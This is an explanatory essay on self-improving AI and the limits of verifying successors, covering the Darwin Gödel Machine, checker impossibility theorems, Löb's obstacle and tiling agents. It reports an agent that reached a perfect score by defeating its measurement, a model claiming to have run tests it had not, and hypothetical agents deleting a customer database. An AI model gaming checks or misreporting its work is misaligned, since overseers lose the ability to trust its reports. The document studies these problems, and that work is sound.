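| Random, plus one self-copying program written by hand | 128 | 22% |

The short runs test whether self-copying programs were present from the start. A single hand-written self-copying program took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. Only three of the unseeded short runs had a takeover, so if the hand-written program is typical, at most about one soup in 70 began with a self-copying program. Mutation was not necessary either, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arise mainly because programs interact and modify themselves.

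Two of them have since revised this reading. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a tool that tests individual programs for self-copying, so they could time the first appearance separately from the takeover. In the interacting soup, the first self-copying program appeared after an average of about 5 million tested programs. Drawing random texts took an average of 29 million. But when they drew texts in which about half the characters were instructions, the average fell to 450,000, and one further adjustment lowered it to 94,000. Interaction is therefore a fairly ordinary way of finding self-copying programs, but these programs still need it to spread, since separate random texts cannot overwrite one another.

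Whether self-copying programs emerge and take over depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, they took over within 1,000 epochs in almost every run. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no takeover after billions of executions unless they supplied a self-copying program, which then took over quickly and often. The shortest one they managed to write in SUBLEQ is 60 bytes long, which may be too long to arise by chance. They have no general theory of which languages allow self-copying programs to emerge.

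### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A language model can read a program, propose an improvement and write it, whereas mutation flips bits blindly. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to rewrite its own code and tests each rewrite. Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier Gödel machine would instead require a proof that the rewrite is beneficial.

The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the surrounding code that supplies the model's instructions and tools. The model never changes. At first the scaffold offers only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round then has five steps:

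1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scores raise an agent's chance and existing offspring lower it, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent examines the records of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents face further tasks.
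5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the test tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems in real Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents could edit parts of files instead of overwriting them, and could try a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

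In one comparison, the original agent wrote every modification, and progress soon levelled off. In another, the system kept only the latest working agent, and one bad change made later improvements harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded them.

A change's description was a poor predictor of its effect. In the SWE-bench run, two agents came from proposals that both aimed for finer control over file editing, but one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%.

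The gains also carried over to other models and to another benchmark. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the search, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. An agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The improvement therefore probably did not come only from tricks specific to one benchmark.

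Zhang and colleagues report one clear case of a higher score without the intended improvement. The model they used sometimes reported passing results for tests it had not run. They set the system to fix this fault, scoring each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided such false reports. One agent reached 1.67 without defeating the measurement. Another reached the full 2.0 after only two modifications, but it did so by defeating the measurement and left the fault in place. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, which they found made such cases less frequent but did not prevent them.

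All of these agents ran in sandboxes with strict time limits, and the archive kept every code change for later review. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour. They warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent steadily worse on properties the benchmark leaves out, such as safety.

### Newer systems

Most of the successors change how the system chooses what to build on. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by its descendants, since an agent with a modest score may be a good starting point for further changes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out its rule. Let s and f be the numbers of tasks that an agent and all its descendants have solved and failed. The system draws a random number for each agent from the distribution

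$$\mathrm{Beta}\big(\kappa(1+s),\ \kappa(1+f)\big),$$

where κ is a constant that controls how widely the draws vary, and the agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. The average draw is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). Suppose one agent solved 7 of 10 tasks but its descendants solved only 20 of 90. Its average draw is about 27%. An agent that solved 5 of 10, with descendants that solved 60 of 90, averages about 65% and is much more likely to become a parent.

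Liu and colleagues keep this rule but give the agent more evidence before each rewrite. They may show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or its own attempt beside another agent's at the same task, instead of a single failed attempt. With the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same scaffold reached 96.9% with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In both cases, the system had rewritten only the scaffold.

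Other systems can change more of themselves. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the procedure that generates modifications is part of the program and can rewrite itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent alters its own tools while working on a task. Testing such an agent before it starts work does not cover the changes it makes later.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, the most recent of these systems, which does not use task scores during its search. In each generation, an agent proposes several changes to its own code and implements each one separately. The underlying model then reads these programs, looks for changes that complement or conflict with each other, and writes a compatible selection into a single successor. The successor replaces its parent if it passes a fixed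 set of checks, such as whether the code compiles and whether its tools respond.

ELITE raised the score on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks from 60.0% to 85.6%. In the same setting, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, less than two tasks ahead of ELITE. ELITE took about a ninth of the Darwin Gödel Machine's time. When Ren and colleagues removed the checks that programs were valid, performance collapsed.

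ELITE shows that reading code can give a model enough information to guide improvement, but it offers less assurance about any particular successor. The fixed checks establish only that the new agent runs. A successor could pass them all and still perform worse than its parent on real tasks, or delete files in some unusual situation.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark counts a task as solved when the agent's code passes that task's tests. The scores, and therefore the gains above, do not measure how many of those solutions would fail stricter tests. Pérez-Acle could measure such a rate for his random programs because he had classified most of them as safe or unsafe by other means, but nobody has a complete list of correct answers for the code in a large software project.

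Zhang and colleagues measured a related gap in the Darwin Gödel Machine, between scores on the tasks used for selection and scores on a wider set. During the search on Polyglot, they tested agents on 50 tasks, and the best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark of 225 tasks, the original agent scored 14.2% and the best agent 30.7%. The gain was 24 percentage points on the selection tasks and 16.5 on the full set, which is nearly a third smaller.

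Part of this gap would arise even if no agent had adapted to the tasks. With 50 tasks, luck alone can move a score by several points. A system that tries dozens of agents and keeps the one with the highest score tends to pick one that was lucky as well as good, so its score tends to fall on new tasks. Developers can allow for this by keeping some tasks out of the search. AIDE², a system that *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions, keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation.

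New tasks do not help if every task omits the same requirement. If no test checks which files a program deletes, an agent can score equally well on old and new tasks while breaking the folder rule. Moser and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a limited score can rise with every accepted update while true performance falls.

### Three causes of surprise

Lehman and colleagues define a surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what somebody expected. They explain it partly by the fact that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. That fact accounts for few of the cases above, which have three different causes:

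| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody could have computed the behaviour by a general method | Whether a rewritten agent will outperform its parent over an unlimited range of tasks; perhaps the moment when a self-copying program appears in a particular soup |
| Nobody looked for the behaviour | The first parasite in Tierra; the organism that counted its steps |
| The test did not express the intention | The empty list; the aircraft brake; the agent with the perfect score for avoiding false reports |

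The theorems apply only to behaviour that nobody could have computed. No checker can correctly decide, for every pair of agents, whether one will outperform the other when time and tasks are unlimited. The soup is a weaker example because its memory is finite and each pair of programs runs for a limited time. Anyone can find out the outcome of a given run by repeating it with the same random numbers. Nobody knows a much faster method or has proved that none exists. The averages are easier to predict, since the measurements by Knierim and colleagues give a fair idea of how long a similar soup will take.

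An ordinary search could have found Ray's first parasite. The ancestor has 80 instructions of 5 bits each, so only 400 programs differ from it by a single bit. Running each through one round of copying would have taken roughly 340,000 instructions, or less than two minutes on Ray's laptop, and one would have produced an offspring of 45 instructions. This is easy to say afterwards, as Lehman and colleagues warn about all such cases. Later arrivals such as the hyper-parasites would also have been much harder to find this way, because 79,800 programs differ from the ancestor by two bits and more than 10 million differ by three.

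Predicting a program's behaviour more accurately does not help when the test does not express the intended behaviour. The tests for the sorting program required only that the output be in order, and a program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement on every input. Even a checker free of the limits that Turing and Rice proved would have accepted it.

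## Systems that must judge their own successors

The researchers who tested the sorting program knew what a correctly sorted list looks like, so they could have written a better test. Correct output is harder to describe in advance when an AI system proposes a more capable version of itself. The new version's best actions may be ones that neither the owners nor the current version would have thought of.

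### Predicting the result without the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met this problem when he tried to write about a person with artificially amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the editor John Campbell's rejection letter as Vinge remembered it: "Sorry—you can’t write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the general claim that in any activity too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Anyone who could always predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making them.

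As one reader of the entry objects, a person could in theory work through Deep Blue's calculation on paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and a person examining one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The principle is therefore about predicting moves unaided and in time to use the prediction.

People can still know a good deal about the result. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the chess champion Garry Kasparov with a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same next move for both in any position, yet he expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, when a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know, the visitor cannot predict a single turn but can confidently predict that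 they will arrive. The visitor only has to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city.

*Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. For each position, you write down how likely you think each of Deep Blue's possible moves is, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. Your prediction for the next move is the same for both players, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

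A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gives an everyday example of this. A thermostat set to 20 °C makes a room's temperature predictable, but nobody can say when the heating will switch on without knowing the weather and the number of guests. The thermostat does whatever is needed at the time to keep the room at that temperature.

This kind of prediction covers only the result the system is steering towards. The visitor has good reason to expect to arrive, but knowing the destination doesn't give them reason to expect the friend to keep to the speed limit. Arrival is a liveness property, while keeping to the limit is a safety property, which must hold along the whole route. An AI system that is very good at freeing disk space will predictably free it, but it might do so by deleting the customer database.

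### Yampolskiy's unpredictability claim

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) makes the stronger claim that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any human, even if its final goals are known, and that completely safe AI is therefore impossible. The paper's proof is that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence.

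The proof is Vinge's Principle in another form, and it has the same limits. A person could predict the system's decisions by slowly running a copy of it, without becoming as smart as the system. The argument also rules out only predicting every decision. People could still predict that a superintelligent accountant would add two and two to get four. Yampolskiy himself accepts that people can make better-than-random statistical predictions, and that Deep Blue's developers could predict that it would try to win.

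A guarantee of safety does not require predicting particular actions, so his conclusion about safety does not follow. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they could make sure that every move was legal by having the program choose from a list of legal moves. Arbital applies the same idea to successors. Whoever approves a successor's design must do so without knowing the successor's exact inputs, internal states or outputs, so they have to rely on general statements of the form "every action that the successor takes will have this property".

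Yampolskiy makes a stronger point when he observes that a goal can usually be reached in countless ways, most of them with harmful side effects. As in the airport example, knowing a system's goal is therefore not enough to show that its actions will be safe. The remaining problem is how a checker could establish a general statement about all the successor's actions, or even that the successor is an improvement.

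### A candidate that is good if rejected

Moser and colleagues prove that no checker that always halts can accept exactly the true improvements. They use a very simple measure of performance:

$$J(p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p \text{ halts on input } 0 \text{ and returns } 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Let the current agent p be a program that returns 0, so that J(p) = 0. A checker `approves(p, q)` always answers yes or no to the question whether q should replace p. By Kleene's recursion theorem, somebody can write a candidate q that has access to its own text:

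```python
def q(x):
    if approves(p, own_text):
        return 0
    return 1
```

If the checker accepts q, q returns 0 and is no better than p, so the checker is unsound. If the checker rejects q, q returns 1 and is better than p, so the checker is incomplete.

The argument works for any score that depends only on behaviour, provided that one possible behaviour scores higher than another, and the simple score is used only for convenience. The candidate runs the checker on itself, then imitates the lower-scoring program if the checker accepts it and the higher-scoring one if the checker rejects it.

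Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first theorem is close to Rice's theorem. Once the current agent is fixed, "scores higher than p" is a property of the candidate's behaviour, and no procedure can decide it. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that uses the checker as one of its parts. They regard this candidate as the formal counterpart of a system that learns what its evaluator rewards and exploits that knowledge.

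In practice, owners may not need a verdict on every candidate. They could use a *searcher*, whose task looks easier. It receives the current agent and the code of a *proposer*, a program that generates an endless list of candidates. The searcher must return a real improvement if the list contains one, and may report that it found none only if the list contains none. Rice's theorem does not directly cover this task, because the searcher can skip difficult candidates as long as it finds an improvement.

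The second theorem of Moser and colleagues rules out such a searcher too. The proposer in their proof lists a special candidate q first, followed by endless copies of the current agent p. Candidate q runs the searcher on this very proposer and returns 0 if the searcher chose q, and 1 otherwise. That leaves three possibilities:

- The searcher returns q. Then q returns 0 and is not an improvement.
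- The searcher returns a copy of p, which is not an improvement on itself.
- The searcher reports that it found nothing. Then q returns 1, and the searcher has missed the only improvement on the list.

Giving the searcher the proposer's code does not help, because the proposer contains the searcher's code as well.

### Random, secret and human checkers

Real checkers are less transparent than the one in the proof. A reward model may involve chance, for example, so Moser and colleagues consider a checker that tosses coins and is wrong about any given pair with probability at most one third. If this checker always halts, an ordinary program can replace it by running it on every possible sequence of tosses and accepting the candidate if the total probability of acceptance is at least one half. For a checker that tosses ten coins, that means 1,024 runs. The replacement would always be right,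 which the first theorem rules out. Coin tosses can therefore hide the next verdict from the proposer, but they do not let the checker decide questions that an ordinary program cannot.

Keeping the checker's code secret prevents an outsider from writing q directly, but q still exists. The secrecy also tends to weaken, because the proposer learns something about the checker from each acceptance or rejection, and more from a reviewer's written feedback. A checker that changes with experience does no better in the worst case, because at any moment it is in some particular state, and the theorem gives a candidate that defeats it in that state.

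Many systems now divide the work between several models, with one proposing changes and another reviewing them. Moser and colleagues show that the theorem still applies to these systems, because a program can simulate all the models and the messages between them. They note that the self-referential candidate cannot arise if the proposer has no information about the reviewer. This condition is strong because it rules out feedback, shared records and any ability to model the reviewer's preferences.

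The theorems cover only procedures that a computer can carry out and that always halt, so human judgement falls outside them. Moser and colleagues treat this as a reason to leave some decisions to people outside the automated loop. An engineer who reads q and knows the checker's verdict can see at once what q will do. A second program could do the same, but a new candidate would then defeat that program. Whether an engineer has the same weakness depends on whether a program could reproduce the engineer's judgement, a question the theorems do not address. They also give no reason to think that people judge successors well.

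### Restoring the guarantee with limits

Owners can make the searcher's task possible by limiting the number of candidates, the number of steps for generating each one, and the number of steps T for testing it. The searcher then measures the current agent, generates each candidate in turn, runs it for at most T steps and returns the first one that scores higher. With 1,000 candidates and a million steps for each generation and each test, this takes about two billion steps. Moser and colleagues prove that the searcher returns only candidates that improve the bounded score, and that it always finds an improvement if the proposer generates one within the limits.

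As in the budget theorem, the self-referential candidate runs out of time while still running the searcher. It therefore scores 0, and the searcher correctly rejects it. The limits may vary from one update to the next, as long as the searcher can compute them before it starts.

For agents that interact with an environment, Moser and colleagues also require finitely many possible actions and observations, a fixed number of rounds, a limit on computation in each round, and probabilities and rewards that are fractions. The searcher can then calculate an agent's expected reward by going through every possible history, but with ten possible observations and twenty rounds there can be 10²⁰ histories. If the rewards can be arbitrary computable numbers, two scores may agree to every decimal place calculated so far, and no procedure can always tell whether one is higher. A checker can deal with this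 by accepting a candidate only when its score is higher by a fixed margin.

All these guarantees concern the bounded score, which can rise while true performance falls, as Moser and colleagues also proved.

### The Gödel machine

A checker that demands a proof can avoid false approvals without a time limit on behaviour. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a system in *Gödel Machines* in 2003. *2006* (2007), a survey of the history and future of AI, summarises how it works. The machine's initial software includes a utility function, which is a formula for how well the machine is doing, and axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself and what the designers know about the environment. A proof searcher systematically generates pairs of a proof and a program until it finds a proof that rewriting the software with the paired program will increase utility. The machine then carries out the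 rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The proof must show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for another rewrite, so Schmidhuber calls every such rewrite globally optimal. The claim depends on the axioms and the utility function. If the shop's utility function rewards free disk space and leaves out the folder rule, the machine could correctly prove that deleting the database is useful.

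Moser and colleagues show that any checker that accepts a new program only after proving it better than the old one must miss infinitely many real improvements. A program could list every pair (p, q) that the checker would ever accept by generating all possible proofs. But no program can list exactly the pairs in which q is better than p. Suppose q returns 1 on input 0, and p either returns 1 on that input or never halts. Then q is better than p exactly when p never halts, so a program that produced the complete list would eventually confirm every such case of non-halting, which no program can do. The checker must miss infinitely many pairs, because if it missed only finitely many, a programmer could complete the list by adding them.

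In this example, the hard part is proving that the current agent is bad. If the current agent is known to score 0, anyone can confirm that q is better by running q until it returns 1. For the folder rule, the hard part is proving that the successor complies. If the current agent breaks the rule, every compliant program is an improvement in that respect, but no sound checker can confirm all of them.

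According to *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), if the software has no provably useful rewrite, humans will not find one either. This is reasonable if people have to prove the benefit from the same axioms, but engineers often accept a change because it does well in tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its benchmark score without proving anything about its changes. It therefore had no guarantee that the changes it accepted were improvements, but requiring proofs would probably have blocked this progress.

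### Löb's theorem and the trust problem

A Gödel machine that replaces its proof searcher will then act on proofs that the new searcher finds. To approve the replacement, it needs some reason to rely on those proofs before they exist.

Suppose that the shop's AI system reasons in a formal theory T and acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that uses the same theory and follows the same policy. Let Safe(b) mean that action b is safe, and let □φ mean that T contains a proof of the statement φ. By reading the successor's code, the system can prove

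$$\text{the successor performs } b \;\rightarrow\; \Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(b).$$

To approve the successor, it needs to conclude that b is actually safe. The missing step is

$$\Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(b) \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{Safe}(b),$$

which asserts that if T proves the action safe, then it is safe. Anybody who relies on T seems committed to this, but T can hardly ever prove it. *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, applies to every theory T with a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs:

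$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in a few steps:

1. Assume that T proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom.
2. The extended theory can then prove that T contains no proof of φ.
3. If T contains no proof of φ, adding "φ is false" to T cannot produce a contradiction. The extended theory can carry out this reasoning too, so it proves its own consistency.
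4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that, so the extended theory is inconsistent.
5. Since adding "φ is false" leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

The system can therefore prove the missing step for an action b only if it can already prove that b is safe. To show that the successor's proofs are reliable for every possible action, T would have to prove every action safe, including deleting the customer database. Proving the step only for the actions that the successor will take would require working out those actions in advance, which Vinge's Principle rules out. Researchers call this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*.

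The obstacle arises only when approval depends on trusting the successor's reasoning. If the successor's delete command refuses every path outside the log folder, the system can prove from the code that the successor will obey the folder rule, whatever the successor believes. The system could also check each of the successor's proofs before the successor acts on it. This requires no general trust in the successor's reasoning, but the old system must keep running and approve every action the new one takes.

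### Successors with weaker theories

The simplest way round the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. If we add to T the assumption that whatever T proves is true, the resulting theory implies that proofs in T are reliable, though it still cannot show this about its own proofs. Repeating this gives a stack of theories, each of which implies that proofs in the theories below it are reliable.

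An agent that starts 100 levels up can approve a successor at level 99, which can approve one at level 98, and so on. If the shop's system rewrites itself every night, it reaches the bottom after 100 nights and can approve no further successors on this basis. Mathematicians can extend the stack to infinite levels, but any descent from there still ends after finitely many steps. Each successor also proves less than its predecessor. For example, the theory one level above T can prove that T is consistent, which T cannot prove.

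### Tiling agents

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) looks for agents that can approve successors of the same strength. It calls them *tiling* agents because each approves a highly similar successor, and the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

One of their constructions turns the stack upside down, so that each theory Tₙ trusts the next one, Tₙ₊₁, and the chain never ends. In its plain form this is inconsistent. T₀ can convert any of its own proofs into a proof in T₁ by raising all the indices by one, so trusting T₁ amounts to trusting itself. Löb's theorem then lets it prove everything. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prevent the conversion by attaching a condition to each act of trust:

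$$\psi(n)\;\rightarrow\;(\Box_{n+1}\varphi\rightarrow\varphi).$$

Here □ₙ₊₁ means provable in Tₙ₊₁, and ψ(n) means that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in some much stronger theory, such as the set theory ZFC. An agent can establish ψ(n) for any particular n by decoding n and checking, but it cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for all n, because that would prove ZFC consistent. It therefore can no longer convert its proofs all at once.

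This gives an endless chain of agents whose theories never fall below a fixed strength, but it also gives them an odd false belief. T₀ can prove that ψ(n) fails for some n, so the agent believes that ZFC contains a contradiction, which nearly all mathematicians reject. A designer would have good reason to worry about what else such an agent might conclude from that belief.

Their other construction, *parametric polymorphism*, adds a symbol k for a whole number whose value the agent does not know. As long as k is greater than zero, the agent may accept what its successor proves, with k replaced by k − 1. If the successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, its predecessor can conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps. The theory is consistent however large k is, so we can choose, from outside the theory, a value large enough for any number of steps we need.

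A participant in the discussion *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that such an agent never learns anything about k, so it never discovers that k has run out and can always approve another successor. But it is unclear what k would stand for in the world, or what it would mean for an agent to believe a theory with an unexplained number in it. The same participant places these results at the first stage of a longer programme. They apply to *satisficers*, agents that accept any action meeting a fixed criterion. The next stage deals with agents that improve on a fallback plan.

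### Logical induction

Both constructions allow only certainty, because an agent either proves a statement or does not. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, proposed *logical induction*, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them. They treat each probability as the price of a bet. The main requirement is that no betting strategy that a computer can carry out in polynomial time may win unlimited money while risking only a limited amount.

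A form of self-trust follows from this requirement. Roughly, if a logical inductor assumes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, its present probability for that statement, under that assumption, is at least about 90%. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the inductor does not treat its later beliefs as necessarily true.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes remaining problems with logical inductors. An inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to make them coherent. Its probabilities also cover only finitely many statements at any one time, and a statement describing all its current beliefs is much too long to be one of them. This makes it hard for the agent to plan around what it might believe later. Even a mature inductor would give the shop's owners only a high probability that its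 successor obeys the folder rule, not a guarantee about every run.

### A result from 2025

Demski and colleagues asked when an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to modify itself. Many agents do have a reason. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $10. After tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying is a pure loss, and agents that follow standard decision theories refuse. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself before the toss into one that pays.

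An agent that follows *updateless decision theory* does not have this reason to rewrite itself. It takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in, so it pays. Demski and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, an updateless agent that chooses its response to each situation separately never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent needs to know only that it will follow the same decision rule later, not what it will do, so the result is consistent with Vinge's Principle.

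The assumptions are demanding. Each modification may change only one response and may not trigger further modifications. Another assumption rules out coordination problems between the agent's own choices. For example, suppose an agent receives $10 for pressing a green button twice, $5 for pressing a red one twice and nothing for a mixture, and its memory of the first press is erased. If it thinks the other press is red with a probability above two thirds, it presses red. Pressing green both times would pay more, so this agent would benefit from a rewrite.

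A third assumption is that the agent values its best later choice correctly, or too highly, before knowing what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they consider it almost a violation of Vinge's Principle. They describe their theorems as mathematical sketches. The result also concerns only the agent's motives. An agent with no wish to change itself would keep a harmful goal as readily as a harmless one.

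### Whether a certified property survives the next update

Even if the owners have certified the current version, they still need to know whether the property will survive the next update. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, from June 2026, represents self-modification as an update rule Φ, a procedure that turns each program text x into the text of its successor, Φ(x). For a property P, it considers the programs whose status does not change:

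$$\mathrm{PRESERVE}=\{\,x : \varphi_x \text{ has } P \iff \varphi_{\Phi(x)} \text{ has } P\,\}.$$

The paper proves that, under three conditions, no procedure can decide this set. First, a program that never produces a result must lack P, and so must its successor. Second, at least one program that has P must have a successor that lacks it. Third, any two programs with the same behaviour must have successors with the same behaviour. Whether a program belongs to the set then depends only on what the program computes, so Rice's theorem applies directly. The paper describes the result as Rice's theorem one level up.

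Because of the condition about behaviour, the proof does not cover much of what people mean by self-modification. An AI system that rewrites itself works on its own text, and two differently written versions of the same routine may well lead it to make different changes.

The theorem does not imply the paper's further conclusion that no algorithm can tell whether a system known to have the property now will still have it after the next update. In the paper's example, P is the property of halting on every input, and the successor halts on no input except possibly 0, so any version that has P loses it at the next update. The set is undecidable here only because no algorithm can decide which programs have P to begin with.

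The conclusion is true for some other update rules. Let P be the property of returning 1 on input 0. Suppose that the successor, given input 0, runs the current version on 0 and then on 1, and returns the first answer once both runs have finished. If the current version has P, the successor has it exactly when the current version halts on input 1. No procedure can decide whether every program halts on input 1, even among programs already certified to have P.

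Owners might appoint a second AI system to supervise the first, a third to supervise the second, and so on. The paper argues that this chain never ends, because each supervisor must be as capable as the system below it and so needs certifying too. The argument is strong for supervisors that must analyse arbitrary behaviour and also modify themselves. It does not apply to a supervisor that only checks proofs, because a proof checker can be a short program that never changes, however capable the system that wrote the proofs.

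A system can have lasting certification even if its behaviour keeps changing, contrary to the paper's broadest claim. Suppose every update to the log-tidying routine changes only the wording of its summary. The routine's behaviour changes each time, but if the first version obeys the folder rule, so does every later one. The owners can check that an update changes only the wording by comparing the old and new code, though they would have to reject every improvement to the code that deletes files.

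## Limits on the length, running time and language of new code

Comparing old and new code works only while updates change very little. Owners who want real improvements could instead let the system write any code below some limit of complexity, in the hope that simple code is easy to judge. The limit could apply to the code's length, running time, language or components. Any such limit helps guarantee behaviour only if somebody can establish what the permitted programs do.

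### Length and Chaitin's theorem

Length is the easiest limit to enforce, because it depends only on the program's text. As *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* notes, a checker can always decide whether a machine has at most 100 states. Short programs can still be very hard to analyse, as the six-state machines show, but owners might hope for a formal theory that could settle every program below their limit. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin worked out how much such a theory has to contain.

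Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, treats a theory as a program that lists its theorems, and measures the theory by that program's length in bits. He measures a string s by I(s), the length of the shortest program that prints s and stops. A million repetitions of 000101 make a string of six million bits, but a very short program prints it. Most strings have no such regularity, and the shortest program for them is about as long as the string itself. *Chaitin's incompleteness theorem* states that there is a constant c such that, for every theory of n bits whose theorems of this kind are all true,

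$$\text{if the theory proves } I(s)>m,\ \text{then } m<n+c.$$

To see why, suppose that a theory could prove such statements for much larger m. We could then write a program that searches the theorems for a string s whose I(s) provably exceeds the program's own length, and prints s. The program's length would be only the n bits of the theory plus a fixed number of bits for the search. But since the program prints s, I(s) is at most the program's length, so the theorem about s is false.

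The same limit applies to halting. If a theory of n bits settled whether each program of up to m bits halts, we could run all those that halt, collect what they print and pick the first string that is missing. No program of up to m bits prints this string, so we would have proved that its I exceeds m. Therefore m can exceed n by at most a constant. For any larger m, there is at least one program of up to m bits whose halting the theory cannot settle.

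About n bits of axioms are also enough to determine which programs of at most n bits halt, if they are the right bits. There are 2,097,151 programs of at most 20 bits, so a 21-bit number can record how many of them halt. Anyone who knows that number can run all the programs side by side until that many have halted, and the remaining programs will never halt. No procedure can compute this number for every program length, so Chaitin (1982), in *Gödel's Theorem and Information*, imagines God supplying it. Proofs from such a compact axiom are also enormously long.

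An owner who raises the length limit by a million bits therefore needs about a million more bits of axioms for the theory to settle every permitted program. Some long programs are still entirely predictable, such as one that prints "hello" and then contains a million blank lines. A theory of n bits also doesn't automatically settle every program shorter than n bits. ZFC, if consistent, cannot settle the 215-state machine, whose rule table takes about 525 bytes.

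Owners might prefer to measure a program's length by that of the shortest program with the same output, so that comments and padding do not count. In *Algorithmic information theory*, Chaitin calls a program *elegant* if no shorter program produces the same output, and shows that a program longer than n + c bits cannot be proved elegant from n bits of axioms, where c is a constant. A checker could sometimes confirm that a program is within the limit by finding a short equivalent. But if the limit is well above the length of the checker's axioms, the checker can never prove that a program exceeds it.

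### Two ways round a length limit

This line of Python has 30 characters:

```python
exec(open("notes.txt").read())
```

A short interpreter can run whatever program the file `notes.txt` contains. If the limit covers code but not data, the system can store a program of any length in that file. More generally, Chaitin defines a universal computer as one that has an equivalent of every program for any other computer C, with each equivalent at most sim(C) bits longer than the original. The number sim(C) is fixed for each C because the extra bits encode an interpreter, whose length does not depend on the program it runs.

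The owners could count every file that the new code reads as part of its length. But the shop's routine has to read logs, whose length depends on how many customers visit. Calling a language model raises a similar problem, since one short line of code can send a prompt and carry out the reply.

A system can also add a lot of code through many small updates, each within the limit. If the shop allows 200 new characters a night, the system can add 73,000 in a year. Limiting the total length stops this growth, but short changes can still do harm in combination. Suppose on Monday the system adds a line that writes the paths of the largest files on the disk to a list. On Tuesday it adds a line that deletes every file on the list. Both lines are short, and together they may delete the customer database.

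A sound checker for the folder rule would reject Tuesday's line, because the rule has to hold whatever the list contains. If every piece of code obeys the rule on every input, the pieces also obey it when run one after another, whereas limiting the length of each piece does not guarantee that the sequence obeys the rule.

### Programs whose loops always end

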